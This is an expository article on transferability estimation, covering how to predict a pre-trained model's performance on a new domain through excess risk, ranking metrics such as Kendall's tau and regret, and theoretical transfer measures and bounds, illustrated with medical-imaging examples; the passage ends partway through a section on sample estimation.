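# Transferability Estimation: Predicting How Well a Model Will Perform on a New Domain

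## What is to be predicted, and from what data

Transferability estimation is a branch of machine learning that predicts how well a model trained on one body of data will perform on another, without fully retraining every candidate model. It is part of transfer learning, which reuses what a model has learned from plentiful data on a task that has little data of its own. Anyone can now download many trained models, but none is best on every task. *Benchmarking Self-Supervised 3D Medical Vision Foundation Models and Transferability Estimation* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 23 models on nine tasks of outlining organs, lesions or vessels in three-dimensional scans, and seven different models came first on at least one task.

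A hospital might have 20 pre-trained models and 500 labelled scans, but no budget to fine-tune all 20 models (continue training each one on its scans). Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026) studied a similar case in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*. They fine-tuned 12 models on 546 breast ultrasound images and tested each on 156 others. The best model reached an accuracy of 0.885 (138 correct images) and the worst 0.776 (121 correct). Four models tied for second place, with four fewer correct images than the best. For a hospital in this position, avoiding the bad models matters more than finding the best one.

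The time needed to try every model depends on the size of the models and the data. Tang and colleagues recorded 1,820 hours of computing jobs to fine-tune all 23 candidates on seven tasks, or about 11 hours for each model on each task. Passing the sampled scans once through every model, without training, took 12.4 hours for all seven tasks. Many estimation methods need only this pass and some arithmetic on its output. Tang and colleagues did not time the arithmetic.

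### Three quantities with one name

Papers use the word "transferability" for three different quantities, and a good estimate of one can be a poor guide to another.

One meaning of transferability is a classifier's error on new data when the classifier is left unchanged. For example, a hospital might use a tumour detector exactly as another hospital trained it. *Quantifying and Improving Transferability in Domain Generalization* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) uses this meaning, which assumes that both hospitals use the same set of labels. If the hospital has labelled scans, it can measure one detector's error by counting its mistakes on them. The paper's theory addresses the harder question of whether every classifier that does well on the old data will also do well on the new data.

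A second meaning is performance after adaptation to the new data. Nguyen, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Simple Transferability Estimation for Regression Tasks*, define it for models that predict a number, such as a patient's age from a scan:

$$\mathrm{Tr} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\|y - k^*(w^*(x))\|^2\right]$$

Here $x$ is a new scan, $y$ its true value, $w^*$ the part of the old model that is kept, and $k^*$ a new final part fitted to the target data. The value is the negative of the expected squared error, so higher is better. Nguyen and colleagues then point out that most uses don't require this number, since someone choosing among models needs only their order. They therefore require only that a score be higher for one candidate than for another exactly when the true transferability is higher. Such a score can be on any scale. A hospital could use it to pick the best of 20 models and still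 not know whether that model will be right 90% of the time or 60%.

The last meaning of transferability is the gain over using the target data alone. Zhan and Zeng (2023), in *To transfer or not transfer*, subtract the expected loss of a model trained only on target data from an upper bound on the expected loss with transfer. They advise transferring if the result is negative and advise against it otherwise. A negative result means that transfer helps, as far as the bound's assumptions hold. But the rule may reject transfer that would help, because the bound may be loose.

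Suppose a detector trained elsewhere has 30% error on the hospital's scans before fine-tuning and 12% after, while a model trained from scratch on the 500 scans has 10%. The first quantity is then 30% error, the second 88% accuracy, and the third a loss of two percentage points. This detector could be the best of the 20 candidates and still not be worth using, an outcome researchers call negative transfer. Tang and colleagues found that a network that started from random weights came second of 23 at estimating age from brain scans, ahead of all seven networks of the same design that had first been trained on the full collection of some 114,000 scans. Claßen and colleagues note that current scores for ranking models do not detect such cases. A hospital can check for them by adding a model trained from scratch to its shortlist.

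### Risk and excess risk

A domain is a joint distribution of inputs and labels: for the hospital, the scans that its machines produce together with the diagnoses that go with them. The source domain is the one on which a model was trained, the target domain the one on which someone wants to use it. A new scanner changes the domain, and so does a new rule for what counts as a tumour. (Usage varies here. Zhan and Zeng keep "domain" for the inputs and call the labelling side the "task".)

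The risk of a classifier $h$ on a domain $D$ is its expected loss there,

$$\epsilon_D(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\ell(h(x), y)\right]$$

where the loss $\ell$ puts a price on each prediction. With the 0-1 loss, a mistake costs 1 and a correct answer 0, and the risk is simply the error rate. A detector that misjudges 60 of every 500 scans in the long run has a risk of 12%.

Training picks a classifier from some set, the hypothesis class $\mathcal{H}$. A very small class would be all rules of the form "report a tumour if the brightest spot exceeds $t$", with one rule for each threshold $t$. A large one is every setting of the weights in a given neural network. The excess risk of $h$ is its risk minus the lowest risk that the class allows on that domain:

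$$\epsilon_D(h) - \inf_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} \epsilon_D(h')$$

Error and excess risk can move in opposite directions. Suppose a detector has 5% error on the source domain, where the best classifier in its class has none, and 12% on the target domain, where the best has 10%. Its excess risk falls from five points to two, so it is closer to the best classifier in the class on the new scans, even though its error rises by seven points and transfer seems to have failed. No classifier in the class could avoid the remaining ten points of target error, perhaps because the images are blurred or radiologists disagree about the labels.

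A hospital deciding whether to trust the detector with patients needs to know its 12% error, while someone asking whether a better choice of classifier would help needs the excess risk of two points. Excess risk is harder to obtain because the lowest possible risk is seldom known. Excess risk also depends on the class of classifiers considered. If a larger network could reduce the lowest possible target risk to 6%, the same detector would have an excess risk of six points. Zhang and colleagues define their transfer measure as the largest amount by which target excess risk exceeds source excess risk over a set of classifiers.

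### Frozen features and fine-tuning

A pre-trained model is a network already trained on a source domain. Its feature extractor turns an input into a list of numbers, and its head turns those numbers into a prediction. ResNet-18, the image network that Claßen and colleagues used throughout, produces 512 numbers per image. If the extractor's weights stay fixed, these numbers are the image's frozen features. The hospital can compute them once for its 500 scans and then train a new head, with only 1,026 weights, to classify each scan as "tumour" or "no tumour".

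Fine-tuning also changes the other weights, about 11 million of them in this network. It often gives better results, but it is the step that takes the most computation. Renggli, Pinto and colleagues (2020) warn in *Which Model to Transfer?* that a classifier on frozen features can fall well short of a fine-tuned model. The ranking would stay the same if every candidate fell short by the same amount, but when fine-tuning improves some candidates much more than others, the ranking on frozen features can differ from the ranking after fine-tuning.

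The "true" performance after fine-tuning also depends on how one fine-tunes and what one measures. Renggli and colleagues trained 46 models on 19 tasks with two learning rates and five repetitions, a total of 8,740 training runs, and used the median of the five repetitions as the reference for each pair. The measure can matter as much as the training recipe. On the breast images, Claßen and colleagues tuned the models separately for each measure and found that a model pre-trained on slides of colon tissue came second by accuracy but eleventh of 12 by AUROC, the probability that a model gives a random diseased case a higher score than a random healthy one. A transferability score gives only one ranking per set of images, so it cannot match both orders.

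### Grading a prediction

To test a score, researchers fine-tune every candidate after all and compare the two orders. The usual yardstick is Kendall's tau. You, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *LogME*, write it for $M$ models with scores $S_i$ and fine-tuned performances $T_i$ as

$$\tau = \frac{2}{M(M-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{sgn}(T_i - T_j)\,\mathrm{sgn}(S_i - S_j)$$

where sgn is 1 for a positive number, -1 for a negative one and 0 for zero. Each pair of models adds 1 if score and performance agree on which is better, and subtracts 1 if they disagree. The sum is then divided by the number of pairs. Identical orders give 1 and reversed orders give -1. Without ties, $(\tau+1)/2$ is the share of pairs that the score puts in the right order.

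Suppose four models A, B, C and D reach 88%, 87%, 84% and 78% after fine-tuning, and their transferability scores are 0.7, 0.8, 0.5 and 0.1. The scores put A and B in the wrong order but rank every other pair correctly. Five of the six pairs agree and one disagrees, so Kendall's tau is (5 - 1)/6, or 0.67.

Tau would also be 0.67 if the score had swapped C and D, a mistake that does the hospital no harm. Weighted tau gives more weight to the top places. Vigna (2014), in *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties*, proposed it after ranking the pages of English Wikipedia by two measures of importance, the number of incoming links and PageRank. The two lists had nearly the same pages at the top, yet tau was only 0.75, because the order of millions of obscure pages was mostly noise. The weighted tau was 0.95. SciPy, a software library that many of these studies use, by default gives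 a pair at ranks $r$ and $s$, counted from zero, the weight $1/(r+1) + 1/(s+1)$. With four models, the top pair weighs 1.5 and the bottom pair 0.58, out of a total of 6.25.

| Pair that the score swaps | Kendall's tau | Weighted tau | Accuracy lost by taking the top-scored model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B (first and second) | 0.67 | 0.52 | 1 point |
| B and C (second and third) | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0 |
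| C and D (third and fourth) | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0 |

Some papers report Pearson correlation instead, which uses the values themselves and not just their order:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)(T_i - \bar T)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (S_i - \bar S)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (T_i - \bar T)^2}}$$

The bars denote averages. Pearson correlation is 1 when the points lie on a rising straight line. It is 0.98 for the four models above, even though the score ranks the wrong model first. The correlation is high mainly because of D, which is clearly weaker than the other models. Spearman correlation, also common, applies the same formula to ranks. Papers that use different measures can therefore report figures as far apart as 0.98 and 0.52 for the same predictions.

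Regret measures how much accuracy the hospital loses by choosing the wrong model, which none of these coefficients does. Renggli and colleagues let a method choose $B$ models to fine-tune, and define regret as the expected accuracy of the best model in the whole pool minus that of the best model among those $B$. In the example, fine-tuning only the top-scored model gives a regret of one point, and fine-tuning the top two gives zero. They also divide regret by the chosen model's error, so that easy and hard tasks become comparable. Here that error is 13 points, so a regret of one point is a relative regret of 7.7%. Regret also shows when the choice of model hardly matters. On a set of blood-cell images, every model that Claßen and colleagues fine-tuned on the full training set reached an AUROC of at least 0.99, so even a reversed ranking would have led to almost no loss in performance.

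### What the available data allow

One can choose a model without looking at the target data, for instance by taking the one with the best accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. When Renggli and colleagues tried such rules, relative regret exceeded 25% on 30% of the datasets in two of their pools of models. The rules could not pick out specialist models that suited the task.

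The hospital can do better with labelled target data, and its 500 scans put it in the most studied setting. *Occam's model* (2025) defines the problem as finding a high-performing model without fine-tuning or access to the source data. In their survey, *Understanding Knowledge Transferability for Transfer Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) call methods for this setting "source-free" and those that also use the source data "source-dependent". The source data allows a direct comparison of the two domains, but the owners of medical models can rarely share their patients' scans.

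Without target labels, any estimate of target performance depends on assumptions. If two hospitals had identical scans but opposite labels, a detector with 5% error at one would have 95% error at the other, and no one could tell from the scans alone. Zhan and Zeng give an upper bound on target risk that needs no target labels. It is the sum of the source risk, a distance between the source and target inputs, a term for the classifier's smoothness, and a constant computed from the source labels alone, which replaces the unknown distance between the source and target labels. This replacement is not valid in general. If every source label is 0 and every target label is 1, the distance between the labels is 1 but the constant is 0. The bound is therefore reliable only when there is some other reason to think that the labels behave alike in both domains.

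| Data at hand | Quantity that can be estimated | The hospital's question |
|---|---|---|
| Labelled data from both domains, same set of labels | Error of an unchanged classifier on each domain; difference in excess risk | Will detectors that work well elsewhere work well here? |
| Labelled target data and the models, no source data | Order of the models after fine-tuning | Which few of the 20 should we fine-tune? |
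| Source data and at least some labelled target data; label sets may differ | Order of source datasets or models; gain over target data alone, by way of a bound | Which outside collection is closest to our task, and is it worth using? |
| Source data and unlabelled target data | Error of an unchanged classifier, under assumptions about the labels | Is the detector still reliable on scans that nobody has read yet? |

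## Measuring the gap in excess risk between two domains

Zhang and colleagues compare excess risks over a whole set of classifiers to find out whether every detector that works well at another hospital will also work well here.

### The definition

In their view, a good criterion of transferability has three properties. It is computable in practice. It guarantees that any near-optimal source classifier is also near-optimal on the target domain. Under it, similar domains are transferable to each other, and dissimilar ones can be too.

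The near-optimal set of a domain $D$ contains every classifier in the class $\mathcal{H}$ whose excess risk on $D$ is at most some amount $\delta$:

$$\mathcal{H}_D(\delta) = \{h \in \mathcal{H} : \epsilon_D(h) \le \inf_{h' \in \mathcal{H}} \epsilon_D(h') + \delta\}$$

Zhang and colleagues call a source domain $\mathcal{S}$ $(\delta_S, \delta_T)$-transferable to a target domain $\mathcal{T}$ if

$$\mathcal{H}_\mathcal{S}(\delta_S) \subseteq \mathcal{H}_\mathcal{T}(\delta_T)$$

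With $\delta_S = 0.01$ and $\delta_T = 0.03$, every detector within one percentage point of the best on the source scans is within three points of the best on the target scans. The values of $\delta_S$ and $\delta_T$ matter because excess risk never exceeds 1 with the 0-1 loss, so every source transfers to every target if $\delta_T$ is 1. Transferability can also be chained. If hospital A is (0.01, 0.03)-transferable to B, and B is (0.03, 0.08)-transferable to C, then A is (0.01, 0.08)-transferable to C.

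For each $\delta_S$, the smallest valid $\delta_T$ is the largest target excess risk of any classifier whose source excess risk is at most $\delta_S$. *Help Me Help You* (Hanneke and Kpotufe, 2024) calls this value, as a function of $\delta_S$, the weak modulus of transfer.

### Three transfer measures

Nobody can check every near-optimal classifier in a large class one by one. Zhang and colleagues therefore summarise the gap between the domains in a single number. Let $\Gamma$ be some set of classifiers from $\mathcal{H}$, and let $\epsilon_\mathcal{S}^*$ and $\epsilon_\mathcal{T}^*$ be the lowest source risk and the lowest target risk within $\Gamma$. The one-sided transfer measure is

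$$T_\Gamma(\mathcal{S}\|\mathcal{T}) = \sup_{h \in \Gamma}\left[(\epsilon_\mathcal{T}(h) - \epsilon_\mathcal{T}^*) - (\epsilon_\mathcal{S}(h) - \epsilon_\mathcal{S}^*)\right]$$

the symmetric measure is

$$T_\Gamma(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{T}) = \sup_{h \in \Gamma}\left|(\epsilon_\mathcal{T}(h) - \epsilon_\mathcal{T}^*) - (\epsilon_\mathcal{S}(h) - \epsilon_\mathcal{S}^*)\right|$$

and the realizable measure is

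$$T^r_\Gamma(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{T}) = \sup_{h \in \Gamma}\left|\epsilon_\mathcal{S}(h) - \epsilon_\mathcal{T}(h)\right|$$

The one-sided measure is the largest amount by which target excess risk exceeds source excess risk. The symmetric measure is the largest difference in either direction, which suits two hospitals that want to exchange detectors. The realizable measure compares the errors themselves. It equals the symmetric measure when both lowest risks are zero, known as the realizable case. Even when the lowest risks are unknown, the symmetric measure is at most twice the realizable one.

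To connect these measures with the definition, let $\Gamma$ be the near-optimal source set $\mathcal{H}_\mathcal{S}(\delta_S)$. If the one-sided measure is at most $\delta$, the target excess risk of every classifier in the set exceeds its source excess risk by at most $\delta$. The source excess risk is at most $\delta_S$, so the source is $(\delta_S, \delta_S + \delta)$-transferable to the target. Conversely, if the source is $(\delta_S, \delta_T)$-transferable, the one-sided measure is at most $\delta_T$, because it subtracts a nonnegative source excess risk from a target excess risk of at most $\delta_T$. The definition and the measure are therefore equivalent up to a slack of $\delta_S$.

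The first half of this argument holds only if the lowest target risk within $\Gamma$ equals the lowest in the whole class $\mathcal{H}$. Suppose every near-optimal source detector has 40% target error, while another detector in the class, which does poorly on the source scans, has 5%. The one-sided measure is zero because all the detectors in $\Gamma$ have the same target error, even though each is 35 points worse than the best detector in the class.

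This can happen in medicine. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, cite an earlier example of a skin lesion classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. If the ink reflects information missing from the image, the best classifier on such data has to use it. A classifier that ignores the ink may then fall outside the near-optimal source set, even if it is better on unmarked lesions. Zhang and colleagues note that one can meet the condition by adjusting $\delta_S$. But raising $\delta_S$ until the set includes the best target classifier also adds worse ones, which weakens the guarantee.

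The one-sided measure also gives a bound on target error. For every $h$ in $\Gamma$,

$$\epsilon_\mathcal{T}(h) \le \epsilon_\mathcal{S}(h) + T_\Gamma(\mathcal{S}\|\mathcal{T}) + \epsilon_\mathcal{T}^* - \epsilon_\mathcal{S}^*$$

This bound is the definition of the measure with its terms rearranged. The last three terms add up to the largest value of $\epsilon_\mathcal{T}(h) - \epsilon_\mathcal{S}(h)$ in $\Gamma$, so the bound is a detector's source error plus the largest increase in error from source to target among the detectors in $\Gamma$. It holds even when the condition above fails. For the detectors with 40% target error, the measure is zero, but the bound is correct because it includes $\epsilon_\mathcal{T}^*$, which is 0.4.

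### Different domains, same threshold

In Zhang and colleagues' main example, each input is a number $X$ between -1 and 1. In both domains the label is 1 when $X$ is below zero and -1 otherwise. The domains differ only in how often inputs fall on each side of zero. In the source, 10% are below zero and 90% are above, and in the target these proportions are reversed. Within each half the inputs are spread evenly. The class consists of threshold classifiers $h_\rho$, which predict 1 for inputs below $\rho$ and -1 for the rest.

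If label 1 means a tumour, the source could be a screening clinic where 10% of scans show a tumour, and the target a cancer centre where 90% do. A threshold at zero has zero error in both places. A threshold at -0.1 misses one tumour in ten, which is 1% of all scans at the clinic and 9% at the centre. In general, a threshold $\rho$ below zero has source error $0.1|\rho|$ and target error $0.9|\rho|$. A threshold above zero gives false alarms instead, with source error $0.9\rho$ and target error $0.1\rho$.

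The thresholds with a source error of at most 0.01 range from -0.1 to about 0.011. The largest target error in this range is 0.09, at -0.1. The lowest risk is zero in both domains, so excess risk equals error, and the source is (0.01, 0.09)-transferable to the target. The transfer measure is 0.09 - 0.01, or 0.08.

The guarantee weakens quickly as the allowed source error grows. With an allowed source error of 0.05, the target error can reach 0.45. At 0.1, the near-optimal set includes a detector that never reports a tumour, whose error is 10% on the clinic's scans but 90% on the centre's. The clinic's data are therefore good for choosing a detector for the centre only if the chosen detector is very accurate at the clinic.

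### Why the measure uses excess risk

Zhang and colleagues give another example of why one should subtract the lowest risks. The source has half its cases on each side of zero, with the same labels as before and no noise. In the target, 40% of cases follow the same rule, and the other 60% have labels that are effectively coin flips. Any classifier gets half of that 60% wrong, so the target error is at least 30%. The threshold at zero achieves this minimum and has no source error.

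The source and target have the same best threshold, so the plain difference in error of 0.3 overstates the failure of transfer. Moving the threshold from zero to $\rho$ adds $0.5|\rho|$ to the source error but only $0.2|\rho|$ to the target error, because any threshold gets half of the random labels wrong. Thresholds with a source excess risk of at most 0.01 lie within 0.02 of zero, so their target excess risk is at most 0.004. The one-sided transfer measure is zero, while the realizable measure is 0.3.

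The target-error bound still includes the unavoidable 30%, through the term $\epsilon_\mathcal{T}^*$.

### Comparison with total variation

The total variation between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to the same event. In the example of the clinic and the cancer centre, a scan shows a tumour with probability 0.1 in one domain and 0.9 in the other, and no event differs by more, so the total variation is 0.8. (Zhang and colleagues define it on a scale twice as large, on which it is 1.6.)

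A classifier making a mistake is also an event, so its error can differ between the domains by at most their total variation, and its excess risk by at most twice that. Domains with a small total variation therefore always transfer to each other. Domains can also transfer when their total variation is large, as the clinic and the centre show. For a detector with 1% source error, the total variation bound guarantees only that the target error is at most 81%, when in fact it is at most 9%.

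However, Zhang and colleagues prove that if $\Gamma$ contains every possible binary classifier, total variation on their scale is at most four times the realizable measure, so a small measure does imply similar domains. Their proof lets a classifier output a third value that always counts as a mistake. They call this assumption mild, but the result depends on it. Suppose that all labels in both domains are coin flips and that the domains share no inputs. Without the third value, every classifier has 50% error in both domains, so the realizable measure is zero even though total variation is at its maximum.

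Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, name two drawbacks of using total variation to compare input distributions. It cannot be estimated accurately from finite samples of arbitrary distributions. It also considers every possible event, although the only events that matter are those on which classifiers in the chosen class can make mistakes.

### The bound from input divergence

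To avoid both drawbacks, Ben-David and colleagues use a divergence that depends on the class of classifiers. It considers how often two classifiers disagree, and takes the pair for which this frequency differs most between the domains:

$$d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{T}) = 2\sup_{h,h' \in \mathcal{H}}\left|\Pr_\mathcal{S}[h(x) \ne h'(x)] - \Pr_\mathcal{T}[h(x) \ne h'(x)]\right|$$

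Disagreement between two classifiers does not depend on the true labels, so unlabelled scans are enough to estimate this divergence. For two labels and the 0-1 loss, the bound on target error, leaving out a term for sampling error, is

$$\epsilon_\mathcal{T}(h) \le \epsilon_\mathcal{S}(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}d_{\mathcal{H}\Delta\mathcal{H}}(\mathcal{S},\mathcal{T}) + \lambda, \qquad \lambda = \min_{h' \in \mathcal{H}}\left[\epsilon_\mathcal{S}(h') + \epsilon_\mathcal{T}(h')\right]$$

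The joint error $\lambda$ is the smallest sum of source and target error that a single classifier can reach. Call that classifier $h^*$. The proof has three steps:

1. The target error of $h$ is at most the target error of $h^*$ plus the share of target inputs on which $h$ and $h^*$ disagree.
2. That share is at most the share of source inputs on which they disagree, plus half the divergence.
3. The share of source inputs on which they disagree is at most the source error of $h$ plus the source error of $h^*$.

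Adding these up gives the bound, where $\lambda$ is the sum of the two errors of $h^*$. Ben-David and colleagues explain that if $\lambda$ is large, no classifier does well on both domains, so we cannot expect to find a good target classifier by training on the source alone.

For the clinic and the cancer centre, $\lambda$ is zero because the threshold at zero is perfect in both. Half the divergence is 0.8, because this threshold disagrees with the detector that never reports a tumour on 10% of the clinic's scans and 90% of the centre's. A detector with 1% source error therefore has a bound of 81%, the same as from total variation. The bound is loose because the divergence includes the detector that never reports a tumour, which has 10% source error and which nobody would choose.

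In the example with noisy labels, the inputs have the same distribution in both domains, so the divergence is zero. The joint error $\lambda$ is 0.3, so the bound is the source error plus 0.3. Zhang and colleagues' bound gives the same total but splits it differently among its terms. The large $\lambda$ makes transfer look unpromising, but the transfer measure is zero, which means that the source leads to the best target classifier available.

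| | Clinic and cancer centre | Noisy target labels |
|---|---|---|
| Source excess risk allowed | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Largest target excess risk | 0.09 | 0.004 |
| One-sided transfer measure | 0.08 | 0 |
| Symmetric transfer measure | 0.08 | 0.006 |
| Realizable transfer measure | 0.08 | 0.3 |
| Total variation | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| Half the input divergence | 0.8 | 0 |
| Joint error $\lambda$ | 0 | 0.3 |

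Zhang and colleagues prove that their bound is never looser than the older one. Their bound adds to the source error only the largest rise in error, from source to target, of any classifier in $\Gamma$. The older bound holds for every classifier in the class, including the one with that rise, so the amount it adds, half the divergence plus $\lambda$, must be at least as large. Their bound requires target labels, which the divergence does not. But $\lambda$ also depends on target labels, so anyone who applies the older bound without them has to assume that $\lambda$ is small.

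Other work left out classifiers with high source error before Zhang and colleagues did. *On Localized Discrepancy for Domain Adaptation* (2020) restricts Ben-David and colleagues' divergence in this way. In *On the Value of Target Data in Transfer Learning*, Hanneke and Kpotufe (2020) had already defined the largest gap in excess risk between the domains over classifiers that are near-optimal on the source, which is essentially the symmetric transfer measure. In a later paper, they describe Zhang and colleagues' version as a rediscovery.

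### Label shift in the PACS images

Zhang and colleagues also argue that the older bound can be loose on real data, because differences in how common each label is between domains can make $\lambda$ large. They measured these differences in PACS, a collection of 9,991 images in seven categories. Its four domains are photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. The table gives the total variation between the label frequencies of each pair of domains, on a scale from 0 to 1.

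| | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art painting | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.30 |
| Cartoon | | 0.18 | 0.24 |
| Photo | | | 0.37 |

The value of 0.37 means that one would have to relabel at least 37% of the photos to give them the same mix of categories as the sketches. Many methods try to make a network's features look alike in every domain. If the features of photos and sketches had exactly the same distribution, any classifier on these features would predict each category as often for photos as for sketches. Since the true category frequencies differ by 0.37, the classifier's error rates on photos and sketches would add up to at least 0.37, so $\lambda$ would also be at least 0.37.

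Without such matching, label shift does not necessarily raise $\lambda$. For example, the clinic and the cancer centre have a label shift of 0.8 but a joint error of zero, and the shift appears in the input divergence instead. The PACS figures suggest that the bound is loose on these images, but they do not measure how loose it is.

### Differences and ratios

A transfer measure is a difference between two excess risks, but their ratio can be more informative. For the clinic and the centre, target excess risk is at most nine times source excess risk. With the noisy labels it is 0.4 times. A result by Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Based In-Context Learning*, explains both factors. In slightly different notation, it is

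$$\text{target excess risk} \le \beta + \frac{c}{\kappa}\cdot\text{source excess risk}$$

where they measure excess risk against the best possible classifier of any kind. The number $c$ limits how much more or less common any input can be in the target than in the source. The number $\kappa$ compares how strongly the labels favour the likelier class in the two domains, and is higher when the source labels are clearer. The last number, $\beta$, is the largest share of target inputs for which the source labels fall short of $\kappa$, for instance because they favour the opposite class.

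Tumour scans are nine times as common at the centre as at the clinic, so $c$ is 9. The labels are equally clear in both places, so $\kappa$ is 1 and the factor is 9. In the other example, the inputs are equally common in both domains, so $c$ is 1. An input below zero has label 1 with probability 1 in the source and 0.7 in the target. These probabilities exceed one half by 0.5 and 0.2, so $\kappa$ is 2.5 and the factor is 1/2.5, or 0.4. In both examples, $\beta$ is zero.

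More source data cannot remove $\beta$. Zhu and colleagues prove that any method that learns from source data alone has an expected target excess risk of at least about $\beta/2$ on some domains. For example, if up to 10% of target inputs might have reversed labels, no amount of source data can guarantee an excess risk below five percentage points.

Sometimes no fixed ratio links the two excess risks. In their 2020 paper, Hanneke and Kpotufe consider a source with few cases near the correct threshold. Moving the threshold by a small distance $t$ might then add $t^2$ to the source error but $t$ to the target error, so a source excess risk of 0.01 would allow a target excess risk of 0.1. If the domains were swapped, a source excess risk of 0.01 would allow a target excess risk of only 0.0001. They call the power that links the two risks the transfer exponent, and criticise the symmetric gap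 for treating the two directions alike. The one-sided measure distinguishes them, but it cannot fall below zero when the domains share a best classifier, so it cannot show that target excess risk is much smaller than source excess risk. In the example with noisy labels, it guarantees a target excess risk of at most 0.01, although the true maximum is 0.004.

### Must every near-optimal classifier transfer?

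Zhang and colleagues concede that their main requirement may seem too strong. They defend it by pointing out that someone with labelled data only from the source cannot distinguish between two classifiers that do equally well there, even though one of them may fail on the target.

Experiments support this defence. *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (2025) examined five decision-making policies that behaved identically when given five jobs. With six to ten jobs, their success rates diverged. D'Amour and colleagues found something similar in deep learning systems for photographs, medical images, language and health records. They trained models in the same way except for arbitrary choices such as the random seed, the number that fixes the random steps in training. The models did about equally well on held-out data from the training domain, but their performance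 differed on tests that changed the conditions.

But D'Amour and colleagues consider only models that a given training procedure could return. Zhang and colleagues' near-optimal set contains every good source classifier in the class, including many that no ordinary training run would produce. A large network can easily tell a photo from a sketch, so its class may contain a classifier that labels every photo correctly and every sketch wrongly. That classifier would belong to the near-optimal set, so photos would not transfer to sketches under the definition, however similar the two tasks are. Training on photos is unlikely to produce it, because nothing in the training data rewards mistakes on sketches.

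With a smaller class of classifiers, the conclusion can be the opposite. Hanneke and Kpotufe give an example in which the source inputs lie on one sphere, the target inputs lie on a larger or smaller sphere with the same centre, and the classifiers are flat boundaries through that centre. The domains share no inputs, so their total variation is 1, yet every classifier in the class has the same excess risk on both. Whether a source transfers therefore depends on the class of classifiers as well as on the data. For neural networks, Zhang and colleagues consider only classifiers close to a trained one, which excludes many artificial cases. However, they still search for the worst classifier in that neighbourhood, which training may never reach.

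The demand is easier to meet when the domains differ little. *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2025) proves that after a small change in the distribution of inputs, near-optimal models remain near-optimal within a slightly looser limit. The dispute is mainly about larger changes. For these, a small transfer measure means that every detector in the set would transfer well, but a large one shows only that some detector in the set would do badly, and it may not be the hospital's.

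The defence also assumes that no target labels are available, although computing the transfer measure requires them. Hanneke and Kpotufe show how such labels can help. Suppose two classifiers are equally good at recognising objects in the source images, but one of them relies on the colour of the background. On the target, that classifier has an excess risk of at least 0.25, while the other's is near zero. The weak modulus is then at least 0.25, however much source data one collects. A modest number of target labels may be enough to rule out the classifier that relies on the background.

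Hanneke and Kpotufe therefore define a strong modulus of transfer. In simplified form, it is the largest target excess risk among classifiers that have a source excess risk of at most $\epsilon_2$ and a target excess risk of at most $\epsilon_1$. More target labels allow a smaller $\epsilon_1$. Suppose the hospital's 500 labelled scans can exclude every detector with a target excess risk above 0.05. That removes the detector with 0.25, and the plentiful source data can then help to choose among the rest. The result can be better than with either dataset alone. But in linear regression with squared error, for example, the guarantee from both datasets together is essentially no better than the guarantee from the more useful one.

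## How many labelled examples the estimate needs

The transfer measure compares true risks, but a hospital has only samples. Zhang and colleagues argue that this adds little difficulty, because estimating transferability is no harder than computing the estimation errors of both domains. The estimation error of the source is the largest difference between true and sample risk over the set $\Gamma$:

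$$\mathrm{est}_\Gamma(\mathcal{S}) = \sup_{h \in \Gamma}\left|\epsilon_\mathcal{S}(h) - \epsilon_{\widehat{\mathcal{S}}}(h)\right|$$

Here $\widehat{\mathcal{S}}$ is a random sample of labelled source scans, and $\epsilon_{\widehat{\mathcal{S}}}(h)$ is the share of them that $h$ gets wrong. The target has an estimation error of the same form. Both estimation errors contain unknown true risks, so we can bound them but not compute them.

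### The lemma behind the claim

For a single classifier $h$, the one-sided measure combines four risks:

$$\epsilon_\mathcal{T}(h) - \epsilon_\mathcal{T}^* - \epsilon_\mathcal{S}(h) + \epsilon_\mathcal{S}^*$$

The proof replaces each of them with its sample value and tracks how far it can move.

1. The target risk of $h$ moves by at most $\mathrm{est}_\Gamma(\mathcal{T})$, by definition.
2. The source risk of $h$ moves by at most $\mathrm{est}_\Gamma(\mathcal{S})$, for the same reason.
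3. The lowest target risk also moves by at most $\mathrm{est}_\Gamma(\mathcal{T})$. The classifier that is truly best on the target has a sample error of at most $\epsilon_\mathcal{T}^* + \mathrm{est}_\Gamma(\mathcal{T})$, and the lowest sample error cannot be higher than that. The same argument with sample and distribution exchanged limits the movement in the other direction.
4. The lowest source risk moves by at most $\mathrm{est}_\Gamma(\mathcal{S})$, again by the same argument.

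The total for any $h$ is therefore at most twice the source error plus twice the target error. If two functions never differ by more than some amount, their largest values cannot differ by more than that amount either, so

$$\left|T_\Gamma(\mathcal{S}\|\mathcal{T}) - T_\Gamma(\widehat{\mathcal{S}}\|\widehat{\mathcal{T}})\right| \le 2\,\mathrm{est}_\Gamma(\mathcal{S}) + 2\,\mathrm{est}_\Gamma(\mathcal{T})$$

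Suppose a detector has 12% error on the target sample, and the best detector on that sample has 8%. On the source sample, the same detector has 7% error and the best has 4%. Its excess risks are four points on the target and three on the source, a gap of one point. If each of the four error rates can be off by one point, the true gap lies between -3 and 5 points.

Zhang and colleagues state only the upper half of the inequality, which guards against overestimating transfer. The lower half helps show that transfer fails. With a sample measure of 0.30 and a slack of 0.095, the true measure is at least 0.205. The realizable measure, which compares errors without subtracting the lowest ones, has only two risk terms and half the slack.

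### From estimation errors to numbers of examples

The estimation error covers every classifier in $\Gamma$ because the measure is a maximum. A search for the largest gap tends to pick classifiers whose sample errors are far from their true errors by chance. Suppose 1,000 detectors all have a true error of 10% and make their mistakes independently. On 500 scans, the highest sample error will typically be more than 14%. A set of classifiers has uniform convergence if its estimation error shrinks to zero as the sample grows, so that even the classifier with the least accurate estimate has a sample error that approaches its true error.

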